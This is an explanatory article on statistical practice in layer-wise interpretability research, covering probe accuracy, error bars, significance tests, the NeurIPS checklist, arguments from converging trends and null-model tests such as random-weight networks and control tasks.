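# Confidence Intervals, Significance Tests and Converging Trends in Interpretability Studies

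## What a layer-wise interpretability study measures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, not only its inputs and outputs. A common kind of study takes a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text), measures something at every layer, repeats the measurement a few times and plots the results against depth. The researchers do the same for several other models and compare the curves. Many then draw their conclusion from the shape the curves share, without a significance test. How well that shape supports the conclusion depends first on what the curves measure and what kind of uncertainty the figure shows.

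### Layers, activations and probes

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and eighty or so in some large ones. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its own contribution to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this total as a sum, which for layer 6 comes to

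h₆ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₆ + m₆)

Here h₀ is the input in numerical form, and a and m are the contributions of a layer's two parts. Attention (a) mostly moves information between words, and the multi-layer perceptron (m) mostly transforms information in place. What layer 2 adds, for example, is still there at layer 6 unless a layer in between cancels it.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Probes are usually linear, with the prediction given by g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g converts the raw output into a label. The researcher fits the probe on some of the sentences and tests it on the rest. Its accuracy is the share of test sentences it classifies correctly, and a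 plot of accuracy against depth is a layer-wise curve.

High probe accuracy at a layer means that the layer's activations contain information about the property. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information. It also does not show that the layer produced the information, because the residual stream may have kept it from a much earlier layer, as they point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). For their own analysis, they therefore preferred the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most steeply, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy.

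Researchers often summarize a curve with one or two numbers. The peak layer is the layer where the curve is highest. The onset layer is the first layer where it passes a stated threshold, which in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is an accuracy of 0.6. To compare networks of different depths, researchers can divide the layer's index by the maximum depth, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) does.

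*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports a layer-wise study of three versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer to predict which task an input belonged to, and averaged the accuracy over 10 random splits of the data. In the smallest version, accuracy peaked around layers 5 and 6 and then flattened or fell. In the middle version it rose steadily, and in the largest it approached 90% in the final layers. The researchers took these trends to suggest that deeper and larger models progressively refine and separate task structure.

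### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher has 1,000 sentences, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment, and a language model, model A, with 12 layers. She randomly divides the sentences into 800 for training and 200 for testing, fits a probe at each layer and records its accuracy. She does this five times, with a new random division and newly fitted probes each time, a procedure called repeated splits. At layer 6 the five scores are 0.84, 0.86, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.83, so the probes got between 166 and 174 of the 200 test sentences right. The mean is 0.85.

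In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a sentiment probe reached 83.1% accuracy at layer 6 of the 12-layer model MDLM and levelled off at about 84% in layers 8 to 11.

### The statistical terms

The standard deviation is the typical distance of single values from their mean. In the invented example, the five scores differ from their mean of 0.85 by −0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and −0.02. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0010. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of scores, and taking the square root gives 0.016. Some researchers divide by the full number of scores, which would give 0.014 here. The choice matters more when there are fewer scores. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained a syntax probe three times per model and reports standard deviations of up to 0.064, calculated by dividing by three. Dividing by two would raise the largest to 0.079.

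The standard error measures how far the mean would typically fall from the true value if someone repeated the study many times. For independent values, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30, which makes the standard error 30/√36 = 5. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation, which describes the spread of single values, roughly the same.

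A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. For a mean of many values, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so Habibzadeh's is 96 to 116. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes a long run of intervals from valid models, not any one of them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found that people at every level of training misread both intervals and p-values.

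A significance test calculates how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would arise if a stated null hypothesis were true. That frequency is the p-value. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared its probe with 200 runs on shuffled data, which removes any real link between activations and labels. From layer 16 onward the real probe beat all 200, which gives p ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 201 if the real run is counted. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues add that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody chose to display the result because it looked good. This assumption is a concern for a curve with a test at every layer, because some layers may pass by luck.

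An effect size is how large a difference is, not how certain we are that it differs from zero. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) gives two simulated comparisons with the same p-value of 0.001. In one, the group means are 100 and 102, with 135 measurements per group. In the other, the means are 100 and 135, with three measurements per group.

The unit of replication is what a study independently repeats and what its claim generalises over. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example in which two rats from a population with a true mean of 50 are each measured ten times. Treating the twenty numbers as independent produces a 95% interval of about 33 to 40, which misses the true mean. Averaging within each rat first, so that the sample size is two, produces an interval of −46 to 119. That interval is nearly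 useless, but it correctly reflects how little can be learned about all rats from two. In the invented example, the researcher has 1,000 sentences and one language model, so her sample size is one for a claim about language models in general.

### What a shaded band can stand for

Layer-wise figures often have a shaded band around each curve. The band may show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and these differ a good deal in width. Motulsky notes that an interval of one standard error corresponds to a 68% confidence interval with many values but a 58% interval with three. A reader also needs to know what the researchers varied to get the band, which could be any of at least five things.

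| Source of variation | What the researcher redoes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | Draws a new test set, or resamples the old one | The fitted probe and the language model |
| Training split | Divides the same dataset again and refits the probe | The dataset and the language model |
| Probe seed | Refits the probe from another random starting point | The split and the language model |
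| The model's own training run | Trains the language model again from a new random start | The model's design and the labelled dataset |
| Choice of corpus | Gathers different sentences for the same property | The language model and the probing method |

Scores vary with the choice of test sentences even when nothing else changes, because a finite test set is a sample. If a probe's true accuracy is 0.85 and its errors are independent, its score on 200 random sentences has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 0.025. Researchers can also estimate this variation by bootstrap. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* repeatedly resamples the test sentences with replacement, recomputes the scores each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

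Repeated splits change both the training sentences and the test sentences. *RAPTOR* (2026) used five splits for each combination of six models and six datasets, and reported the mean and standard deviation. The 0.016 in the invented example is a standard deviation of this kind. It is harder to say what confidence interval it supports, because all five splits draw on the same 1,000 sentences.

The probe seed matters for probes that start from random numbers and stop after a fixed amount of training. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.064 for one model to exactly zero for another, whose probe scored 0.625 every time. A band drawn from the seeds would have no width for the second model, but its score is still uncertain. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items, and at that size a score of 0.625 has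 a standard deviation of about 0.07 from test sampling alone.

Training the language model itself is expensive, so researchers seldom repeat it. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open models, estimated that 25 runs of each would cost about $10 million, and trained one copy of each. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs for each of the five smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It probed for seven linguistic properties and found that the curves followed similar paths across runs. This is reassuring, but the curves track progress through training with the layers combined, so they bear only indirectly on curves over depth. The runs also agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, and two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers.

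The choice of corpus is the easiest source of variation to overlook, because nobody draws corpora at random. Researchers decide which sentences count as examples of the property, and a probe can find only what those labels define, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used the same probing method on four datasets, but the point in the model's training at which moral distinctions became readable still differed by 4,000 steps between two of them.

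The word "seed" in a caption does not show which of these sources of variation a band covers, because a seed controls the split in *RAPTOR*, the fitting of the probe in *Encoded but Not Decoded* and the training of the whole language model in *PolyPythias*. The best measurements of the sources' relative size come from networks trained for a task, not from probes on a frozen model. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained networks on five image, text and biology tasks and changed one source at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and random initialisation generally caused less than half as much. These proportions may not hold for probes, but they are a reason to doubt that a band over probe seeds captures most of the uncertainty.

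### The conclusion from shape

Suppose the invented study also covers several other models. The figure has one curve per model, each with a narrow band over five splits, and every curve peaks in the middle layers. The paper concludes from the curves' shape alone that language models represent sentiment most clearly at mid-depth.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probed for whether a mathematical problem is solvable. It found a "consistent trajectory" across most of its models, with a peak in the middle-to-late layers, and used this to justify its choice of layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared several model designs on 32 text tasks and found that the best layer is often around mid-depth. Some papers also use formal statistics. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) gave 95% intervals over random seeds and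 ran paired tests layer by layer.

The layer-wise profile that models share in one study can differ from the profile they share in another. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark as Skean and colleagues and also reports a common profile on most kinds of task, but in that profile scores rose, dipped at intermediate depth and recovered, with the best scores typically in the last few layers. Both studies support the claim that the final layer is often not the best one, though their results differ on whether the middle is best. The location of a single peak layer can be even less certain. For one of the five probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the range of layers within one standard deviation of the peak spanned nearly the whole network, and the researchers did not treat that peak as a claim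 about depth.

The invented paper could be making a claim about these sentences in these models, about sentiment in these models, or about language models in general. Its bands over five splits are much more direct evidence for the first claim than for the last. Some researchers would accept the agreement between models as enough evidence for the general claim. Others would first check whether a network with random weights gives the same curve, and still others would check whether the curve keeps its shape under a different but equally reasonable analysis.

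## The view that converging trends are enough

Few researchers defend at length the practice of reading trends without significance tests. Most give their reasons in a line or two, answering a question about error bars and statistical significance on the checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires with every submission.

### The checklist question

The conference's first checklist covered only reproducibility. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), its designers proposed it in late 2018 because recent papers had recurring gaps in their experimental methods, and authors had to fill it in for the 2019 conference. Of the reviewers asked, 34% said the answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

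The present checklist dates from 2021. In *Standard error of what now*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) traces how its wording grew. At first its only line about statistics was on whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The organisers added a mention of statistical significance in 2023 and a long paragraph of guidance in 2024. Under that guidance, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

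Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. They can answer "yes" without running a test if they report error bars or confidence intervals. NeurIPS tells authors that a "no" is generally not a ground for rejection, and gives the amount of computation error bars require as an example of a proper justification. NeurIPS (2022) also told reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. Authors therefore lose little by leaving tests out, but they must give a reason.

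### How interpretability researchers answer

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models. They answered "yes", and their justification ends, "We do not perform formal hypothesis tests." Their curves show the median across layers, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The band measures variation among the layers of one model, not how much the results would change with new sentences or a new training run.

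*ScopeSAE* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activations into many separate features), answers "no" on whether it reports statistical significance. It bases its central claims on robustness analyses across sparsity levels, candidate layers, intervention strengths and four model scales and families, "following standard reporting practice in prior SAE work". The robustness analyses are an argument from converging trends. The appeal to standard practice explains the omission but gives no further reason to believe the results.

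*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) also answered "no", because its error bars are "much smaller than effect size". It added that all effects are statistically significant, which seems inconsistent with a "no". *B-cosification* (2024), an earlier paper on image models, based each result on three training runs and pointed to "consistent behaviour across all our experiments".

Other researchers compute confidence intervals but don't draw inferences from them. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often a new method beats an older one. In one model, the new method won all 11 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the win rate. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but these were layers of the same network, so the researchers say they interpret the intervals "descriptively".

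The custom that *ScopeSAE* appeals to is old in machine learning. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed 121 papers on supervised learning from the 2017 conference. They found that 32% gave confidence intervals, none of which came with an explanation of how they were calculated, and 3% made a formal comparison between methods. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers at a 2023 medical-imaging conference ran significance tests, while over 80% printed the best method's score in bold. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) found that 40% of papers at an information retrieval conference ran significance tests, though only 8% corrected for running many tests. None of these counts covers interpretability, and they mostly concern claims that one method beats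 another, for which a test is easier to define than for the shape of a curve.

### Exploration and the case against routine testing

In a layer-wise study, researchers often form their hypothesis after looking at the figure. Suppose the researcher in the invented example sees that accuracy peaks at layer 6 and then tests whether layer 6 beats the other layers. Her p-value will be too small because she chose layer 6 for its high accuracy in the same data. She would do better to report the peak as an observation and leave the test to a later study with new data.

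Some papers use different kinds of evidence for different claims. *AI Mental Models* (2026), which studies a small network on a benchmark of 64 syllogisms, bases its main claims about performance on cross-validation, in which each item serves once as test data. The researchers also trained the network on five random splits, but only to see whether the patterns they had found inside it recurred. Adding a second processing stage raised the network's test correlation in all five runs, but the gain varied about fifteenfold, from 0.011 to 0.169.

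Recht goes further and doubts that statistical rules improve machine-learning papers at all. He argues that nobody has explained how they would, and that the field's large advances came from researchers trying what felt right. On a benchmark with 15 hard questions, he would look at the answers, because a machine that solves even one of them is interesting. That reasoning suits a claim that something is possible, but it is less suited to layer-wise studies, where the claim is usually about what typically happens and one striking curve cannot establish it.

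In a later post, *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) proposes only one mandate, stronger norms of openness in code, data and models. Openness would help with trends in particular, since anyone could then redraw the curves on other sentences. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is milder. It accepts that checklists can be useful and that new statistical ideas may help language models, but calls the NeurIPS checklist "ridiculously detailed".

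### Five splits and a weak test

The fullest argument against running significance tests on a handful of splits comes from medical imaging. *Spiking Neural Networks for CT-Based Liver Lesion Presence Classification* (Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska, 2025) compares four classifiers that judge whether a patient's scan shows a liver lesion. Three are spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses over time, and one is a conventional network. The researchers randomly split the 131 patients in the main dataset into training, validation and test groups five times, and ran every classifier on the same five splits.

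Because the splits were the same, they could have run paired tests. They chose not to emphasise them because five splits give a test little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference, and are too few to show whether the differences follow the distribution that the test assumes. They judged the classifiers mainly by effect size, consistency across splits and the stability of the scores. They called their confidence intervals approximate and their comparisons "descriptive rather than confirmatory".

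With only five splits, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The test counts the splits that favour each side, and its null hypothesis is that either side is equally likely to win. If the probe at layer 6 in the invented example beats the probe at layer 1 in all five splits, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, even if layer 6 wins by 30 points every time. A paired t-test uses the size of the differences and could give a p-value below 0.05, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal. Both tests also treat the splits as independent, although the splits reuse the same sentences.

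Researchers in other fields have dealt with this overlap by counting wins without computing a p-value from the count. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026) used ten random splits that shared most of their training molecules, so it reported how many of the ten favoured each side "as a measure of stability, not significance". The paper did run significance tests on a single published split, where it could resample groups of related molecules.

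Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, used the same approach for probes. They compared probes on the activations of Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, with models trained on the raw data. For predicting how often a series was sampled, the probe scored 0.766 and the best raw-data model 0.633, and the probe scored higher in all five splits. For predicting which part of a system the data came from, the scores were 0.484 and 0.482, and the probe scored higher in two splits. They interpret a higher score in all five splits as "consistency of direction" within their one benchmark.

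A significance test over five splits is weak, which is a good reason not to run one, but skipping it does not make the five numbers more informative. Each test group in the liver study had about 26 patients, so one patient changed accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. On the main dataset the plain convolutional spiking network averaged 95.4% and the conventional network 91.5%, a gap of about one patient per split. On a second dataset the order reversed, with the spiking network at 81.6% and the conventional network at 89.6%, and the researchers concluded that the ranking depends on the dataset. Comparing the first two averages by eye would have protected a reader against chance no better than a weak test. The argument for skipping the test is much stronger when the gap is many times larger than the spread across splits.

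### A study where the shape carries the claim

Such gaps do occur in layer-wise work. The claim is then often about the whole curve, for example that it stays flat and then rises steeply, and a test between two layers does not address that directly. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) makes this kind of claim about the depth at which a language model's answer to a factual question becomes visible in its activations.

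Rana asked four models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each question he recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, after every layer. He then averaged the activations of all training questions to which the model had given the same answer:

c = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for the n questions that the model answered with, say, "Argentina", and c is the centre of that group, or centroid. To test a layer, he took questions about people, towns and films that were not used in the averages. He measured how often the nearest centroid was the one for the model's actual answer, and called this share readability. It serves the same purpose as probe accuracy elsewhere.

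| Model | Number of layers | Readability one layer before the jump | Readability at the onset layer | Highest readability | Depth of the onset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32% | 71% (layer 15) | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28% | 67% (layer 20) | 92% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 35% | 83% (layer 26) | 92% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 35% | 74% (layer 10) | 86% | 62% |

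Rana drew 95% bands by resampling the people, towns and other subjects of the questions 300 times, and ran no significance test on the jump. A test would probably add little. Even if each percentage came from only 1,000 independent test questions, its standard error would be at most 1.6 points, and the jumps are between 39 and 48 points.

The controls also support the result. When Rana paired each question with the answer to another, randomly chosen question, readability was 6% to 8%. When he replaced the activations with a numerical summary of the question's spelling, readability was 11% to 18%, so spelling cues, such as names that sound Japanese, explain only a little of the result. Neither control uses a network with random weights, the comparison that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes for probes.

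Rana also checked the jump in two ways that do not depend on readability. He first measured how tightly questions cluster around their centroids in the unprocessed activations, since readability uses rescaled ones. The two layer steps around the onset accounted for 16% to 32% of the total rise in tightness, compared with the 5% to 13% expected from an even rise. He then took questions that a model got wrong and shifted the activations from the centroid of the wrong answer to that of the right one. Before the onset layer, this corrected 0% to 1% of the answers. At 90% of the network's depth it corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of the same size produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases. Rana concedes that a late, large shift might write the answer almost directly into the output. The failure of early shifts is more informative, because it places a change in the model's behaviour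 near the layer where the curve changes.

The exact onset depth is less certain than the jump. Rana defines the onset layer as the first layer where readability covers half the distance from chance to its peak, which puts the threshold at about 50% or slightly lower. He gives no interval for the layer this rule selects. Readability in the layers before the jump ranges from 20% to 55%, so in at least one model an early layer may pass the threshold on the test questions. He chose the layer using training questions, where the curve evidently stayed below the threshold until the jump. Choosing the layer with the largest single increase would be less sensitive to these early variations.

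The depth also varies with the model, from 47% to 71%, and the two Llama models differ by 15 points. The jump is 41 to 52 points for country, city and language questions but only 7 to 19 for sports questions, and Rana cannot tell whether this is because sports are not names or because his set of sports was small. The evidence supports a sharp change somewhere in the middle or later layers for questions whose answers are names, but not a typical depth for language models.

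### From a descriptive result to a general claim

Researchers who call a trend descriptive limit their claim to the models and data they measured, but they often drop that limit when they summarise the work. Rana names the four models in his abstract, but his subtitle is "How Language Models Converge on an Answer". In his conclusion, he writes that from the onset layer on, "every question with the same answer sits near one centroid", although at that layer between 17% and 33% of test questions were nearer to a different centroid.

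*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, reports that most of the findings it extracted from the ICLR 2025 conference rest on a single dataset and a single model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) looked for interpretability papers whose wording claims more than their evidence supports, such as language about mechanisms based only on observation, using the language model Claude Opus 4.5 as the main annotator. It warns against citing the rate of mismatches it found as proof that the findings are untrustworthy, and attributes the mismatches to a vocabulary that has not yet settled. Its caution about the findings is fair, but a reader from outside the field will still take the words at face value.

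The timing result reported by Wang and colleagues depends on how the event being timed is defined, a detail their abstract has no room for. They measured how strongly a model's training signal acts on the directions that a probe uses for a concept, and asked whether this measure peaks before the concept becomes easier to read. Their abstract states that the first peak "generally occurs at or before" the steepest rise in the probe's score. In the smaller model, the peak came earlier for 11 of 12 concepts and at the same time for one. In the body of the paper, they report that nearly half of the layer-wise curves have more than one peak, and they give counts for other definitions of the event. If the event is the point where the measure has accumulated half its total, it comes earlier for four concepts, at the same time for five and later for three.

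With the event defined differently, the abstract's wording still holds for nine of the 12 concepts, but most of the evidence that one event comes before the other is gone. A significance test would not have revealed this. Under the original definition, the one event comes earlier for 11 concepts and later for none, so a sign test gives p ≈ 0.001, but that p-value doesn't measure how the result changes with the definition.

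## The view that findings must beat an explicit null model

A probe can beat guessing on a network that has learned nothing, and adding more data splits does not fix this. Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard start from this problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper released in December 2025 and since revised. They argue that researchers should treat an interpretability finding as a statistical inference, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against a null model. A null model is a system that lacks the thing researchers are looking for and goes through the same analysis.

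The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis identified brain regions that predicted the emotions shown. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some of the correlations between its activations and the sentences' sentiment had p-values below 0.05. They regard this as the easy case, because the correlations are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the harder cases, a trained network scores far above chance but no higher than one with random weights.

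### The Monte Carlo p-value

The test that they propose has five steps:

1. Choose a score, such as probe accuracy at layer 6, and compute it for the real model.
2. Build B null models, for example B copies of the network, each with new random weights.
3. Run the whole analysis on each null model, including the training of a new probe.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real one.
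5. Compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Suppose the researcher in the invented example makes 20 copies of model A with random weights. Her probes at layer 6 of these copies have accuracies between 0.66 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.71. None reaches the real model's 0.85, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. If one random copy had scored 0.86, p would be 2/21, or 0.095. The effect size also shrinks, because the real model's probe is 35 points better than guessing but only 14 points better than the average random copy.

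The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1) because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real model is one more draw from the same population as the B null models. With 20 null models, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first. Once the real model ranks first, adding more null models can lower p further, but a wider gap between its score and theirs cannot.

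Some researchers calculate the p-value as b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of null models and b is the number that score at least as high as the real one. This can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that it also produces too many false positives. With 20 null models and a threshold of 0.05, a finding counts as significant when b is zero or one. Under the null hypothesis this happens in 2 of 21 cases, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. They also describe a genetics study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

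The floor on p also matters for a curve with a test at every layer. In a 12-layer model, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p ≤ 0.05/12, so no layer could pass with fewer than 239 null models.

A small p-value is evidence that the trained network is not a typical member of the null population. The researcher still has only one trained network, however many random copies she makes, so the test supports a claim about that network alone.

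### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. They used 20 random networks and tenfold cross-validation each time.

For the sentiment task, they ran 1,000 IMDb sentences through BERT, averaged each layer's activations over the sentence and fitted a linear probe. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, with large effect sizes, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. With 20 null models and a threshold of 0.05, at least one random network must have scored as high as the trained one at every layer.

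A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input. Each word produces its own pattern of numbers, and the average of these patterns over a sentence depends on which words the sentence contains. A probe can learn from the training sentences that the patterns for "awful" and "great" go with different labels. Its success is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment.

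The effect size relative to the random networks still rose clearly in the later layers. Researchers who rely on trends would take this as evidence that sentiment becomes easier to read with depth. The tests at each layer do not refute them, because a non-significant result is not evidence of no difference, and 20 null models give a coarse test. But the rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers share most of their content through the residual stream. It could also have come from sentiment becoming harder to read in the random networks, rather than easier to read in the trained one. A researcher could test the trend directly by comparing the slope of the trained network's whole curve with the slopes from the 20 random networks, which would also preserve the dependence between layers.

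The second task was to label the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. BERT's accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only the middle layers still did significantly better than random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a baseline that always picks the most common label. The null model strengthens the case for a mid-depth peak here because it removes the layers where a random network does about as well.

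The third task came from research on whether language models learn a map of the world. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed their names. The null models had random weights in their layers but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The probe beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations using the embeddings alone. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly at first, but by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. The researchers write that random layers made the coordinates harder to read, but they report that the probe explained about 0.12 of the variation from the embeddings and about 0.38 after the random layers. At least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

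Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the word embeddings, and the layers added a smaller but real contribution. The three experiments cover only two networks, so they show what the test can do but not how many published findings would fail it.

### What different null models test

Random weights are one choice among several. Méloux and colleagues list others, and each supports a different conclusion when the real model beats it.

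| Null model | What the researcher changes | What a higher score for the real model supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Every learned weight | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The weights of the layers only | The layers add to what the embeddings hold |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which input | The activations carry some information about the property |
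| Rotated activations | The axes of the activation space, but not the distances in it | The finding depends on particular axes or directions |
| Control task | The labels, with one random label for each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The amount of training | The property became easier to read later in training |

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the sentiment experiment, BERT's probes did not beat the random networks, but they beat guessing by such a wide margin that they would almost certainly have beaten probes trained on shuffled labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which used 200 shuffled runs, therefore gives good evidence that the activations carry the information but no evidence that the model acquired it in training.

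Rotating the activations does not test an ordinary linear probe. If a researcher multiplies every activation h by a rotation matrix R, a new probe with weights WRᵀ makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, since WRᵀRh = Wh, so every null model would match the real one. Rotation is useful for methods that read individual neurons or reuse a fixed direction without refitting.

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case in which a null model changes how to read a layer-wise curve. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random-weight versions of the same models. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation identified the words that activate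 the feature. For the largest model, the curves of this score across layers overlapped for the trained and random versions, while a control that received random noise instead of word embeddings stayed near chance. The trained models' curves also looked alike across model sizes, and without the random versions, a reader could have mistaken this similarity for evidence about what language models learn.

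Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many different words each feature responds to. In the trained model, features became less tied to single words in deeper layers, but in the random models they did not. The choice of null also mattered, as random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual starting weights did.

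A null model can also replace part of the measuring tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model as it was and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

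### Control tasks

Well before the dead-salmon paper, researchers had worried about what probes measure. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied the language model ELMo and introduced a null built from random labels. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

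A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer had nearly equal accuracy on real parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On random parts of speech, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other scored 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's real and random scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer, which could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words.

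The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. On an untrained network, the probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Compared with the untrained network on accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

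In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to how control tasks are built. A control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. This may make the task too unlike language for a fair comparison.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels and that the model's representations contribute nothing.

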